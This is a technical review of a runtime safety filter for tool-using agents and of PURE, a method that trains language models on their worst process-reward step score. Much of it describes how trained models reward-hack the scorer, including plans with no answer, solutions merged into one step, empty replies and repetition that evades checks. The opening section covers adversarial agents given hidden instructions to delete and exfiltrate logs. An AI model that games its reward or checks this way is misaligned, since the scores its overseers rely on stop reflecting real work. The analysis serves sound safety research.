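Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, designed a filter for agents that call software tools and can take irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. The filter's guarantee doesn't depend on how hard the agent tries to defeat it. Engineers reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether an irreversible action has already happened. For each combination of facts, the filter permits certain types of tool call, always including one that stops and hands control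 to a person.

The highest probability of harm within $k$ steps that any agent could cause is

$$H_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, H_{k-1}(s')$$

where $D(s)$ is the set of permitted calls and $H$ is 1 once harm has occurred. Since harm is permanent, $1 - H$ is the expected minimum of a margin that is 1 when safe and 0 after harm, for the worst permitted agent. The transition probabilities $P$ are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and use the most dangerous values consistent with the data. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the calculation assumes the worst of its possible outcomes.

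This caution mattered in a simulated file system whose logs contained no harmful sequences. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact calculated zero risk, so it permitted everything, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2% of the possible calls, and the adversary never caused harm. They then ran a scripted agent and six language-model agents for 150 episodes each, some with hidden instructions to delete and send out logs. Individual agents caused harm in up to 84.7% of their episodes without the filter, and none caused harm in the 1,050 episodes with it. The filter left a 7B model's task success unchanged at 55.3% and raised a 3B model's from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the smaller model went back for a confirmation it had skipped.

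The failure label here is a set of rules written by engineers, and nobody trained an agent against the filter. But the limit covers every permitted agent, so training couldn't push the risk above it. This holds as long as the chosen facts capture everything that affects what happens next and the engineers have listed every possible outcome of each call. The limit applies only to harms that the rules describe, so in the file-system task an agent could wait for confirmation, overwrite a production file with nonsense and still count as safe.

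## Training language models on their worst step

PURE, a math-reasoning method, trains a language model on the lowest score that a learned process reward model (PRM) gives to any step of its solution. The PRM's scores can be wrong, unlike the exact margins used to train ReGuard, so the language model can gain from the errors. *Stop Summation*, the 2025 paper that presents PURE, identifies the usual practice of adding up step scores as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

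### Ranking solutions and training on them

PURE was motivated by a mismatch in how developers use PRMs. Developers often sample many solutions to a problem and use a PRM to pick the best one, commonly scoring each solution by the minimum or product of its step scores. But when they train a model with the same PRM, they usually add the step scores.

In an early account of the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain why they chose the minimum of the step scores rather than their product. Their PRM gives bad steps negative scores, so two steps at −0.5 would multiply to +0.25. A product also shrinks toward zero in long solutions, so 20 steps at 0.9 score only 0.12.

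The evidence against using the sum to pick solutions is stronger than the evidence for using the minimum. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compared several rules for choosing among eight solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset.

| Rule for choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score of the last step | 88.2% |
| Mean | 87.6% |
| Minimum | 87.5% |
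| Product | 87.3% |
| Most common answer, without a PRM | 87.0% |
| Sum | 85.5% |
| Maximum | 84.5% |

The sum did worse than ignoring the PRM, and the next four rules were within a point of each other. Across all the datasets in the study, the minimum correlated best with correctness, though the best rule varied by dataset. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced the PRM800K dataset, the product did slightly better than the minimum.

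The right rule for combining step scores also depends on how the PRM was trained. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) found that using the last step's score worked better than using the minimum or the product. Its PRM was trained on automatic labels, which estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that such a score already takes the earlier steps into account, so the last one covers the whole solution. The minimum and the product make more sense when each score estimates whether that step is correct, as with PURE's PRM. Practice still varies. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that classify steps and the minimum for those that output other numbers.

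Training a model with the same rule used to rank its outputs doesn't guarantee good results, because a score can work as a filter but fail as a training reward.

### The step scores

The researchers made their PRM by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on the human labels in PRM800K. According to the model card, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, the score after each step is the PRM's estimated probability that the step is good minus its estimated probability that the step is bad. Scores run from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as correct. Steps that the annotators had labeled neutral count as correct too.

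The card includes a sample problem about plastic flamingos. A yard has 18 pink ones, neighbors paint a third of them white, and later they add 18 more pink ones. The yard then has 30 pink flamingos and 6 white ones, a difference of 24. The sample solution doesn't subtract the painted ones from the pink total, so it answers 30. Its four steps score 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08. The mistake is in the second step, which the PRM scores as correct. The only negative score comes one step later, and it puts the minimum just below zero.

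The PRM scored 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. This was slightly above the previous best of 56.5. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The PRM was good by the standards of early 2025, but it still made many errors that a policy could exploit.

### The return and its softened form

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the step scores and let $w$ be the worst step. PURE defines the return of step $t$ as

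$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score in the solution, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led the model to write the worst one. Later steps get zero because they can't change the minimum.

The researchers wanted to keep ordinary training software, which adds up rewards. They therefore replace each step score with a weighted one:

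$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}} \; r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, a set of positive weights that add up to 1, with the most weight on the lowest score. The temperature $T$ controls how concentrated the weights are. As $T$ approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step gets zero. Adding the new rewards from step $t$ onward, without a discount, then gives exactly $G_t$. When $T$ is very large, all the steps get equal weight, so the new rewards add up to the mean score.

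PURE's resistance to padding depends on a low temperature, and the training runs used $T = 0.1$. At that temperature, the honest solution in the earlier padding example has a total of 0.75, compared with a true minimum of 0.70. The wrong solution with seven filler steps has a total of 0.20, the same as its minimum to two decimals. At $T = 1$, the totals are 0.795 for the honest solution and 0.799 for the wrong one, so padding again lets the wrong solution score higher.

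The software gives each new reward to the last token of its step and zero to the other tokens. Developers can also add a verifiable reward for the final answer at the end of the response.

### A nine-step example

*Stop Summation* illustrates the method with a solution from training to a problem on rotating one complex number around another. The first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. The table shows the undiscounted return for each step before subtracting a baseline.

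| Step | Score | Sum | PURE, $T = 1$ | PURE, $T = 0.1$ | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
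| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

Under the sum, the three planning steps have positive returns and the six working steps have negative ones. An update on this solution makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely. Even step 4, which scored 0.90, has a negative return because of the steps that follow it. Repeated updates like this would produce a model that plans and never calculates, which is how the sum-trained model behaved.

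PURE gives every step a negative or zero return, so nothing in the solution becomes more likely. In the paper's illustration, which uses $T = 1$, the largest reduction falls on step 5, the first with a negative score. Training uses $T = 0.1$, where steps 1 to 5 all get returns of about −0.66, so the update doesn't single out the first mistake.

The example has another problem. The paper treats the negatively scored steps as incorrect and compares PURE's response to that of a verifiable reward, which would penalize a wrong final answer. Yet the solution, as printed, is right. After moving the center of rotation to the origin, it computes

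$$\left(\sqrt{2} - 3\sqrt{2}\,i\right)\left(\tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{2} + \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\,i\right) = 4 - 2i$$

and then adds $2 - 3i$ to get $6 - 5i$, the correct answer. The negative scores therefore appear to be false alarms. A verifiable reward would have made this solution more likely, while PURE makes it less likely. The sum does too for the six working steps, so neither rule protects good work from a scorer that underrates it.

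### The baseline

For each problem, PURE samples a group of $K = 8$ responses and compares each one with the other seven. For step rewards, the baseline of response $i$ is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \ne i} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} G_{k,l}$$

where $G_{k,l}$ is the return from token $l$ of response $k$ onward, and zero past the end of that response. $N$ is the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. The advantage of a token is its own return minus $b_i$. When a problem also has a verifiable reward, the training adds the response's reward minus the average reward of the other seven.

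The researchers divide by $N$ instead of by each response's actual length to avoid favoring particular lengths, so the baseline is close to zero when responses are short. If the other seven responses each have 800 tokens and a return of 0.6 throughout, the baseline is 0.6 × 800/8,192, or about 0.06. A response with a return of 0.5 then gets an advantage of +0.44, even though it is worse than the others. The sign of a response's minimum therefore mostly determines whether an update raises or lowers its probability. The low baseline doesn't bias the average gradient, because it depends only on the other responses, but it removes less noise than a baseline near 0.6 would.

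An earlier version averaged over steps instead of tokens, which penalized solutions with many steps and taught the model to write everything as one long step. The researchers also tried PURE with three other ways of estimating advantages, including DeepSeek's group-based method. All four performed similarly for the first 150 training steps. One that used no comparison between responses became unstable around training step 220. Another, which trained a separate network to estimate values, was slightly steadier near the end, but its updates took about 30% more computing time.

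### Differences from a reachability value

Like the safety values from control, PURE uses the lowest later score to evaluate a course of action. But it takes that score from a complete sampled response instead of estimating it with repeated backups, so it doesn't rely on the contraction theorem.

PURE doesn't discount later steps, so it also avoids making distant failures look safe. In the limit of a low temperature, a bad step counts in full whether it comes 2 or 200 steps later. PURE also avoids averaging too early, because it takes the minimum over each whole response before averaging. But it can't learn from an unfinished response, because its softmax weights depend on every score, including those of steps the model hasn't written yet. The rewards that Nägele and colleagues derive for the minimum depend only on the scores so far.

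PURE also differs from a reachability value in how it treats steps after the worst one. A reachability value depends only on the scores still to come, so it would give steps 8 and 9 in the example the lowest of these, −0.32. This is the plain min-form credit $F_t$ from the discussion of policy gradients. PURE replaces it with zero after the worst step, which fits the stated objective, the expected minimum of the whole response, but introduces its own distortion.

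### Differences from the exact gradient

The exact advantage for the expected minimum, derived earlier, is $\min\{0, F_t - m_t\}$, where $m_t$ is the lowest score before step $t$ and $F_t$ is the lowest from step $t$ onward. The comparison with PURE below follows from the two formulas when $T$ is close to zero, but it isn't in *Stop Summation*.

Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.5. If the next step lowers it to 0.4, that step is the new worst one and PURE gives it a return of 0.4. If the next step and all later ones stay above 0.5, the worst step has already passed and PURE gives a return of 0. The continuation that makes the solution worse therefore gets the higher return.

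| Lowest score so far | What happens next | PURE's return | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | It falls to 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | It falls to −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | It stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | It falls to −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| −0.3 | It stays the same | 0 | 0 |

The order is wrong only in the first row, where the new minimum is still positive. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because it lowers both returns by the same amount. Writing $M$ for the lowest score in the whole response, PURE's return for any step after the first is

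$$G_t = M - m_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[F_t \ge m_t]$$

The last factor is 1 if the rest of the response stays at or above the earlier minimum, and 0 otherwise. Using $M$ alone for every step would give the exact gradient. The second term adds an incentive to set a new low when $m_t$ is positive and to avoid one when $m_t$ is negative.

The distortion therefore depends on the sign of the scores from PURE's PRM. If the PRM classifies a step as wrong, the solution's minimum is negative, and PURE correctly discourages going below zero. The distortion affects solutions in which every step scores above zero. In the honest solution with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the first two steps each get a return of 0.7 and the last two get zero, even though the second step is the weakest. The problem should grow as the policy improves, because more solutions will have only positive scores.

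Subtracting 1 from every score would make them all negative or zero and restore the right order everywhere. It would also exaggerate small drops. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would become a fall from −0.5 to −0.6, with a return of −0.6 instead of the exact −0.1. Giving every step the same return, $M$, would avoid both problems but would add noise.

The reversed order doesn't seem to ruin training. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) ran PURE with scores between 0 and 1, so no minimum could be negative. A 7B model trained this way still reached 71.4% on MATH, compared with 69.8% for group-based training on final answers.

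The exact advantage also divides blame differently among the steps when not all the scores are positive. In the nine-step example, the exact advantage is −1.45 at step 5 but only −0.17 at steps 6 and 7, because step 5 had already lowered the minimum to −0.53. PURE gives all three steps −0.70 in the limit.

### Training on sums and minimums

The researchers tested PURE on three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They trained each model in three ways on about 8,000 of the harder problems in MATH. The first used only the PRM, the second used only verifiable rewards for correct final answers, and the third used the PRM on every problem plus verifiable rewards on about 800. Each training step used 64 problems with eight responses each. The KL penalty was small ($\beta = 0.001$).

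With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, both with the PRM alone and with the 800 verified answers added. By step 80, the average score on five math benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The project's notes, *Logs of PURE*, report that by step 300 the model's total PRM reward had risen while its verifiable reward had dropped to nearly zero, which fits the definition of reward hacking.

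With the minimum, the version with some verified answers remained stable through all 500 steps, but the version with only the PRM began to fail at step 270, when its PRM reward rose and its share of correct answers fell sharply. The same failure appeared in every PRM-only experiment, and *Stop Summation* calls it inevitable with this type of PRM. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also saw rapid hacking when they trained policies on a PRM fitted to human labels.

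Taking the minimum delayed the failure by about 245 steps. That gave the policy time to improve, but a developer without verified answers would have had trouble knowing when to stop, because the PRM reward was still rising. The researchers recognized the failure from verifiable rewards that they recorded but did not use in training.

Training with the PRM also took only about 30% of the steps needed with verifiable rewards alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. The PRM-only version did this with half the learning rate. The reduction in time is probably smaller, because the PRM has to score every response. Ding and colleagues found that using a PRM in their own method increased the time per step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds. At that ratio, 30% of the steps would take about half the time.

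### Benchmark results

The next table gives the average percentage of correct answers on all five benchmarks and on the four other than AMC23, which is a set of 40 competition problems.

| Base model | Benchmarks | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All five | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Without AMC23 | 37.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
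| Qwen2.5-7B | All five | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without AMC23 | 35.2 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | All five | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Without AMC23 | 31.9 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 40.4 |

The PRM alone did about as well as verifiable rewards on all three models, without using any answers in training. However, the average listed for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM alone is 49.3, while the five listed scores average 48.3. Either the average or one of the scores is a misprint. An AMC23 score of 65.0 instead of the listed 60.0 would give 49.3.

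The paper's best result, 53.3 with both rewards, leads mostly because of AMC23, where the combined version solved 33 of the 40 problems and the other two versions solved 24 each. On the remaining four benchmarks, it was ahead by less than a point. The results for the other two base models are stronger evidence for combining the rewards, because the advantage over verifiable rewards was still more than three points without AMC23.

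*Logs of PURE* shows how much AMC23 can vary. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both rewards with different amounts of data:

| Problems | Problems with verified answers | AMC23 | Average of five | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 72.5 | 50.9 | 45.6 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 82.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| 80,000 | 8,000 | 67.5 | 49.4 | 44.9 |

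The researchers concluded that more data or more answers didn't necessarily help. But the differences between these runs come mainly from a few AMC23 problems, and without those problems all four averages are within two points of each other.

The researchers also saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported results from the best one in each run. A 500-step run therefore has up to ten checkpoints to choose from. If they chose the checkpoint by its benchmark results, the scores are somewhat too high. Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides the eventual collapse of the PRM-only runs, because the reported scores come from before it.

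### Explaining the collapse

*Stop Summation* gives two reasons why the minimum is more stable. First, its range of possible returns is smaller. With step scores between −1 and 1, the sum for a 50-step solution can be anywhere from −50 to 50, while the minimum stays between −1 and 1. Second, the minimum assigns credit more sensibly, as in the nine-step example.

The mean has the same range as the minimum, so the range can't be the whole explanation for choosing a minimum. Training on the mean would help to separate the two reasons. The closest test compares temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B over 230 steps, because higher temperatures bring PURE's total closer to the mean. A nearly exact minimum ($T = 0.01$) had an average benchmark score of 42.8, the same as a much softer one ($T = 1$), while $T = 0.1$ scored 45.6.

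These differences are also fragile, because most of the gap between $T = 0.01$ and $T = 0.1$ comes from four problems, two in AMC23 and two in AIME24, which has 30 problems. The paper describes the comparison as using both kinds of reward, but the scores for $T = 0.1$ are identical to those in the main results for the PRM alone, so one of the two labels is presumably wrong.

Training with summed scores doesn't always collapse. According to *Logs of PURE*, it was stable when all 8,000 problems had verified answers, and the resulting model averaged 51.2, compared with 50.9 for the minimum with the same data. Enough correct feedback on final answers can apparently outweigh the incentive to collect high-scoring steps. The advantage of the minimum is clearest when verified answers are scarce, which is also when developers most need a PRM.

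*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, says that PURE's theoretical analysis shows better-calibrated process rewards and less overoptimization. *Stop Summation* contains no such result. It supports PURE with the argument about ranges, the worked example and the training runs. A theorem on reward hacking would need some assumption about where the PRM makes mistakes.

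## How language models exploit the minimum

Each collapse in PURE's training left examples of text that the PRM had overrated. *Stop Summation* describes three kinds: plans that never reach a solution, solutions written as one giant step, and replies with almost no content. Repetitive text caused a fourth failure, in a run that also used verified answers.

### Plans without solutions

The planning exploit comes from training on summed step scores. In one problem from the paper, the model must find the sum of three trigonometric fractions, which is 12. Its response has seven steps with headings, each describing something to do, such as rewriting the terms with a trigonometric identity. The last step is to add up the results, but the response never gives a number. A PRM trained to find mistakes can score all seven steps highly, because a plan contains little that could be wrong.

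The minimum also favors stopping after the plan in the nine-step example from the previous section, although *Stop Summation* attributes this exploit to the sum and presents the minimum as the solution. A response that ended there would have a sum of 2.71 instead of 2.54, and a minimum of 0.75 instead of −0.70. Unlike the minimum, the sum also rewards further planning, because another planning step at 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum but leaves the minimum unchanged. Exploits of the minimum should therefore be shorter, and in PURE's runs they were.

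### One giant step

PURE's PRM scores a response at each double line break, so the policy controls how many scores each response gets. An early version of PURE's baseline gave the policy a strong incentive to write responses that get only one score.

That version subtracted a baseline $b$ at every step. Since PURE's weighted step rewards add up to roughly the minimum $M$, a response with $n$ steps had a total advantage at its start of about

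$$A = M - n\,b, \qquad b = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \frac{M_k}{n_k}$$

where $M_k$ and $n_k$ are the minimum and the number of steps for each of the other responses in the group. Suppose the others all have six steps and a minimum of 0.6, so that $b$ is 0.1. A response with the same minimum then gets an advantage of 0 if it has six steps, −0.6 if it has 12, and +0.5 if it has only one. Once every response has a single step, $b$ rises to 0.6 and a two-step response with the same minimum gets −0.6, which makes the habit hard to reverse. When the minimums are negative, the bias favors more steps instead.

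A baseline normally leaves the average gradient unchanged because it doesn't depend on the response being scored. The value of $b$ doesn't depend on the response either, but the formula subtracts it once per step, and the response determines the number of steps.

*Logs of PURE* shows the run converging to one very long step per answer. In one example, the model has to find a median of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It writes the whole solution without a double line break, wrongly places a right angle at the top of the triangle, and answers $\sqrt{545}$, or about 23.3, instead of 30. The PRM gives the whole solution only one score, so it can't single out the mistake.

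The researchers corrected the baseline by averaging over tokens instead of steps. This removed the baseline's penalty on extra steps, but taking the minimum still favors fewer steps.

### Replies with no content

When the researchers used the corrected baseline and trained on the PRM alone, the model eventually wrote replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. *Stop Summation* reports that this was the most common failure in these runs. It attributes the failure to the PRM scoring each step using only the problem and the text so far, so a polite remark gets the same score whether it begins a full solution or is the entire reply.

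Reading order is only part of the explanation, because by the last step the PRM has read the whole response but still has no sign that it is over. As the model card shows, the software inserts the same line-break token after every step and reads the score there, whether or not anything follows. An end marker would show where the response ends, but the PRM would also have to learn that stopping early is a fault, and its training labels cover only whether each step is good.

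The flamingo problem on the card shows how much a policy could gain by stopping early. The first step of the sample solution only proposes to break the problem down and notes that the yard starts with 18 pink flamingos. It scores 0.80. Ending the response there would raise its minimum score from −0.06 to 0.80, even though the PRM's score for that step is correct.

### Repetition that the verifier passed

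Rewarding verified answers reduces the incentive for empty replies, but it can reinforce other bad behavior. One run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on both verified-answer and PRM rewards, with the PRM's share doubled, collapsed at step 365.

The researchers measured repetition by comparing the text from every pair of starting points and recording how long the two passages matched. Until step 360, incorrect responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no visible harm. At step 361, long and highly repetitive responses with correct final answers began to appear. Rewards and accuracy fell sharply within five updates of 512 responses each, or about 2,560 responses in total.

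The verifier passed these responses because it checked only the final answer. The PRM didn't catch them either, which *Stop Summation* attributes to a lack of such text in the PRM's training data. Length may also have sped up the collapse. PURE applies the verifiable reward to every token of a response, so it reinforces about ten times as many tokens in a correct response of 8,192 tokens as in one of 800.

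The researchers then tried giving no reward to correct answers with a high repetition score. This didn't help much, because the model learned to exploit this check too by repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the score couldn't detect.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also reports repetitive text in models trained on two other kinds of step reward. The rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell. An exact minimum gives no direct incentive to repeat good steps, but it doesn't discourage repetition unless the PRM gives the repeated steps low scores. PURE's softened minimum slightly rewards padding. Adding six filler steps that each score 0.95 to the honest solution from the earlier padding example raises its total from 0.75 to 0.79.

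### An independent test

Gadetsky and colleagues ran PURE's code with two new PRMs, using PURE's three base models and three random seeds for each setting. Both PRMs started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used solutions from PRM800K, and one learned from the human labels.

The other PRM, uPRM, used neither the human labels nor the correct answers. To train it, the researchers put about 13 solutions into one prompt, marked a possible first error in each, and measured the probability the original language model assigned to those marks. They then trained uPRM to predict error positions that the original model rated as probable. Judging many solutions together gave better results than judging them one at a time.

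The table shows what happened when each PRM was the only source of reward.

| Policy | PRM with human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Near-empty replies in under 50 iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Near-empty replies after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Near-empty replies from about iteration 30 | One opening step from about iteration 100 |

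The near-empty replies, often just line breaks, earned about 0.65 from the human-labeled PRM. In one run, Qwen2.5-7B changed its behavior again around iteration 300 and began to continue the prompt with remarks such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly."

Qwen2.5-7B exploited uPRM differently, by stopping after a correct opening step. Asked to solve $\frac{c-23}{2} = \frac{2c+5}{7}$, it wrote that it would cross-multiply, copied out the equation and stopped. The reply scored 0.98. Other examples, from iterations 100 to 400, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Even a perfect detector of mistakes would have approved these replies, because their opening steps were correct. The human-labeled PRM also had a scoring problem, because an empty reply has no reasoning to approve.

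uPRM succeeded as the only reward with the two Math models, which contradicts the view in *Stop Summation* that hacking is inevitable when a PRM is used alone. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three math benchmarks after training with uPRM, compared with 43.2% after training with verifiable rewards. Better error detection doesn't explain uPRM's success, since it averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for PURE's PRM. The training runs stopped at 532 iterations, so hacking could still have appeared later.

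Adding verifiable rewards on 10% of the problems had stabilized PURE's training, but it didn't reliably do so here. All three models still hacked the human-labeled PRM. In one run with these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so earlier than it had without them, and one of the Qwen2.5-7B runs failed before its first checkpoint. Adding verifiable rewards also didn't stop Qwen2.5-7B from exploiting uPRM.

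The collapses were at least easy to see, because response length fell sharply while the PRM reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. A developer with no verified answers could watch for these changes and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Differences from PURE's runs

Gadetsky and colleagues kept PURE's group size, KL weight and softmax temperature, but several other settings changed.

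| Setting | PURE | Gadetsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model for the PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| PRM fine-tuning | All weights | Small added set of weights |
| PRM output | −1 to 1 | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Learning rate with the PRM alone | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Maximum response for Math models | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Training steps, Math models | 500 | 532 |
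| Training steps, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 532 |
| Checkpoint used for results | Best | Last, or last before hacking |

The higher learning rate could explain part of the faster collapse, since each update moves the policy further. The score range may also matter. If the training used the probabilities directly, no response could have a negative minimum. Almost every sampled response would then become more likely, because PURE's baseline is close to zero for short responses. Good and bad responses would differ only in how much more likely they became. The flaw in PURE's return that can favor a new low over a steady solution occurs when scores are positive, so it would also apply to every response.

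Narrowing the range of scores also softens the minimum. Converting scores from the range −1 to 1 into probabilities halves the gap between any two of them, so a temperature of 0.1 on probabilities acts like 0.2 on PURE's original scale.

These differences make it hard to say why the human-labeled PRM failed so much sooner than PURE's. They don't explain why it failed sooner than uPRM, because Gadetsky and colleagues used the same settings for both.

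In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, without known answers and compared several sources of reward, including PURE's own PRM. With that PRM, accuracy on a set of 5,000 math problems rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20, then fell to zero around step 40. Two PRMs from another project, ReasonFlux, also led to collapse within 40 steps. This is stronger evidence about the PRMs than about the minimum, because Ye and colleagues did not compare ways of combining step scores.

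### How labels affect the exploit

The two PRMs that Gadetsky and colleagues built differed in their labels and their training method. The human-labeled PRM learned by copying labels, while uPRM learned by reinforcement learning. Either difference could have changed how the policy exploited the reward.

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method, Gadetsky and colleagues used uPRM to label the steps in PRM800K, then trained a third PRM to predict those labels. They trained it the same way as the human-labeled PRM and changed only the labels. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the new PRM, the near-empty replies disappeared, and the policy instead learned to write a complete solution as a single long step. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels.

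The training method may still have some effect, because the policy trained with the original uPRM wrote only an opening step, while this one wrote a full solution. The researchers classify both as one-step hacking, although they affect users very differently. In their example, the full solution correctly finds that 4 is the largest whole number $n$ for which $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{n}{7} < 1$. If the answers stay correct, the main loss is that the PRM can no longer identify which part of a solution is wrong. The experiment also does not show which feature of the human labels made empty replies score well.

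### Why the minimum favors fewer steps

The giant step, the opening step and the empty reply all reduce the number of scores that go into the minimum. Stopping can never lower the minimum, so the exact policy gradient derived earlier pushes the model toward stopping. After the first step, ending the response has an advantage of exactly 0. Continuing has a negative advantage if any later step sets a new low, and an advantage of 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a more accurate PRM cannot make continuing better than stopping.

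PURE's return has the same bias at the end of the first step. In the flamingo example with a nearly exact minimum, ending the response after that step would give a return of 0.80, while continuing gives about −0.06.

An exploit can outscore most honest solutions without scoring very high itself, which helps explain how replies that scored only 0.65 became dominant. If each step of an honest solution had an independent 90% chance of scoring above 0.65, a ten-step solution would have only a 35% chance of keeping its minimum above 0.65. The empty reply would therefore score higher than most complete solutions, even though most individual steps would score higher than it.

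Merging steps helps the policy for a similar reason. Random scoring noise pulls the minimum down further when a solution has more steps. Writing the same work as one step removes this penalty if the PRM scores the combined step as accurately as a short one. The policy can therefore raise its reward by removing line breaks, even when the reasoning stays the same and the PRM is right on average.

The KL penalty does little to prevent any of this at PURE's weight of 0.001. If the original model writes a particular empty reply once in 100,000 responses, a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of $\ln 100{,}000$, or about 11.5, and a penalty of 0.0115. Raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.65 would gain the policy 0.15, which is 13 times the penalty.

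Part of PURE's delay before hacking may therefore be the time it takes to find the exploit. Training samples 512 responses per step, or about 138,000 in 270 steps. A response with a fixed probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 75% chance of appearing at least once among them. Reinforcement can then make it more common.

### Requiring an answer

The simplest remedy is to give unfinished responses the lowest possible reward. On PURE's scale, this could be

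$$R = \min\big\{ g, \; \min_i r_i \big\}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the response contains a final answer and −1 if it doesn't. This has the same structure as the reach-avoid value, with a final answer as the target. "Thank you." would get −1, as would an opening step with nothing after it.

A policy could still meet the completion condition by guessing. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues rewarded answers that matched the most common answer in their group. The model learned to answer 1 to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. All those responses had a final answer, so they would have met the completion condition, and the PRM would have to detect the missing reasoning.

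Requiring a correct answer is safer, but it works only on problems with known answers. For a rough estimate of how many a developer might need, suppose honest solutions have an average minimum of 0.5 and are correct 70% of the time, while an empty reply scores 0.65. If a correct answer adds 1 point on a tenth of the problems, switching to empty replies gains 0.15 per problem and loses an average of 0.07, so switching still raises the score. Preventing that would take known answers on about 21% of the problems. If honest solutions had an average minimum of 0.6 instead, the gain would be only 0.05 and the original 10% would be enough.

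This could be one reason 10% was enough for PURE but not for Gadetsky and colleagues. They gave the two rewards equal weight throughout and suggest that different weights or more verified answers might have helped. The calculation also assumes that the policy can't tell which problems have verified answers. PURE chose these problems at random, so the policy had little information for identifying them at first.

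### Keeping step boundaries fixed

A completion condition wouldn't stop the policy from writing a full solution as one step. Asking for separate steps in the prompt isn't enough either. Gadetsky and colleagues told their models to separate steps with double line breaks, but after training, the policy left out the breaks.

In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) saw step boundaries disappear under a different kind of step reward. They split responses at heading marks and had a language-model judge compare each partial solution with a reference solution. Each section after the first earned its own score minus the previous section's. Before training, 98.3% of responses contained at least one heading mark, but afterward many had only one or none.

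Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to their length limit, which gave overlong responses zero reward. When they trained another model without this limit, its responses kept a wide range of step counts, though the change of model makes the comparison less certain. Their formula may also contribute, because it gives a single-section response an advantage of zero. Such a response can't be rewarded for improving from one section to the next or penalized for getting worse.

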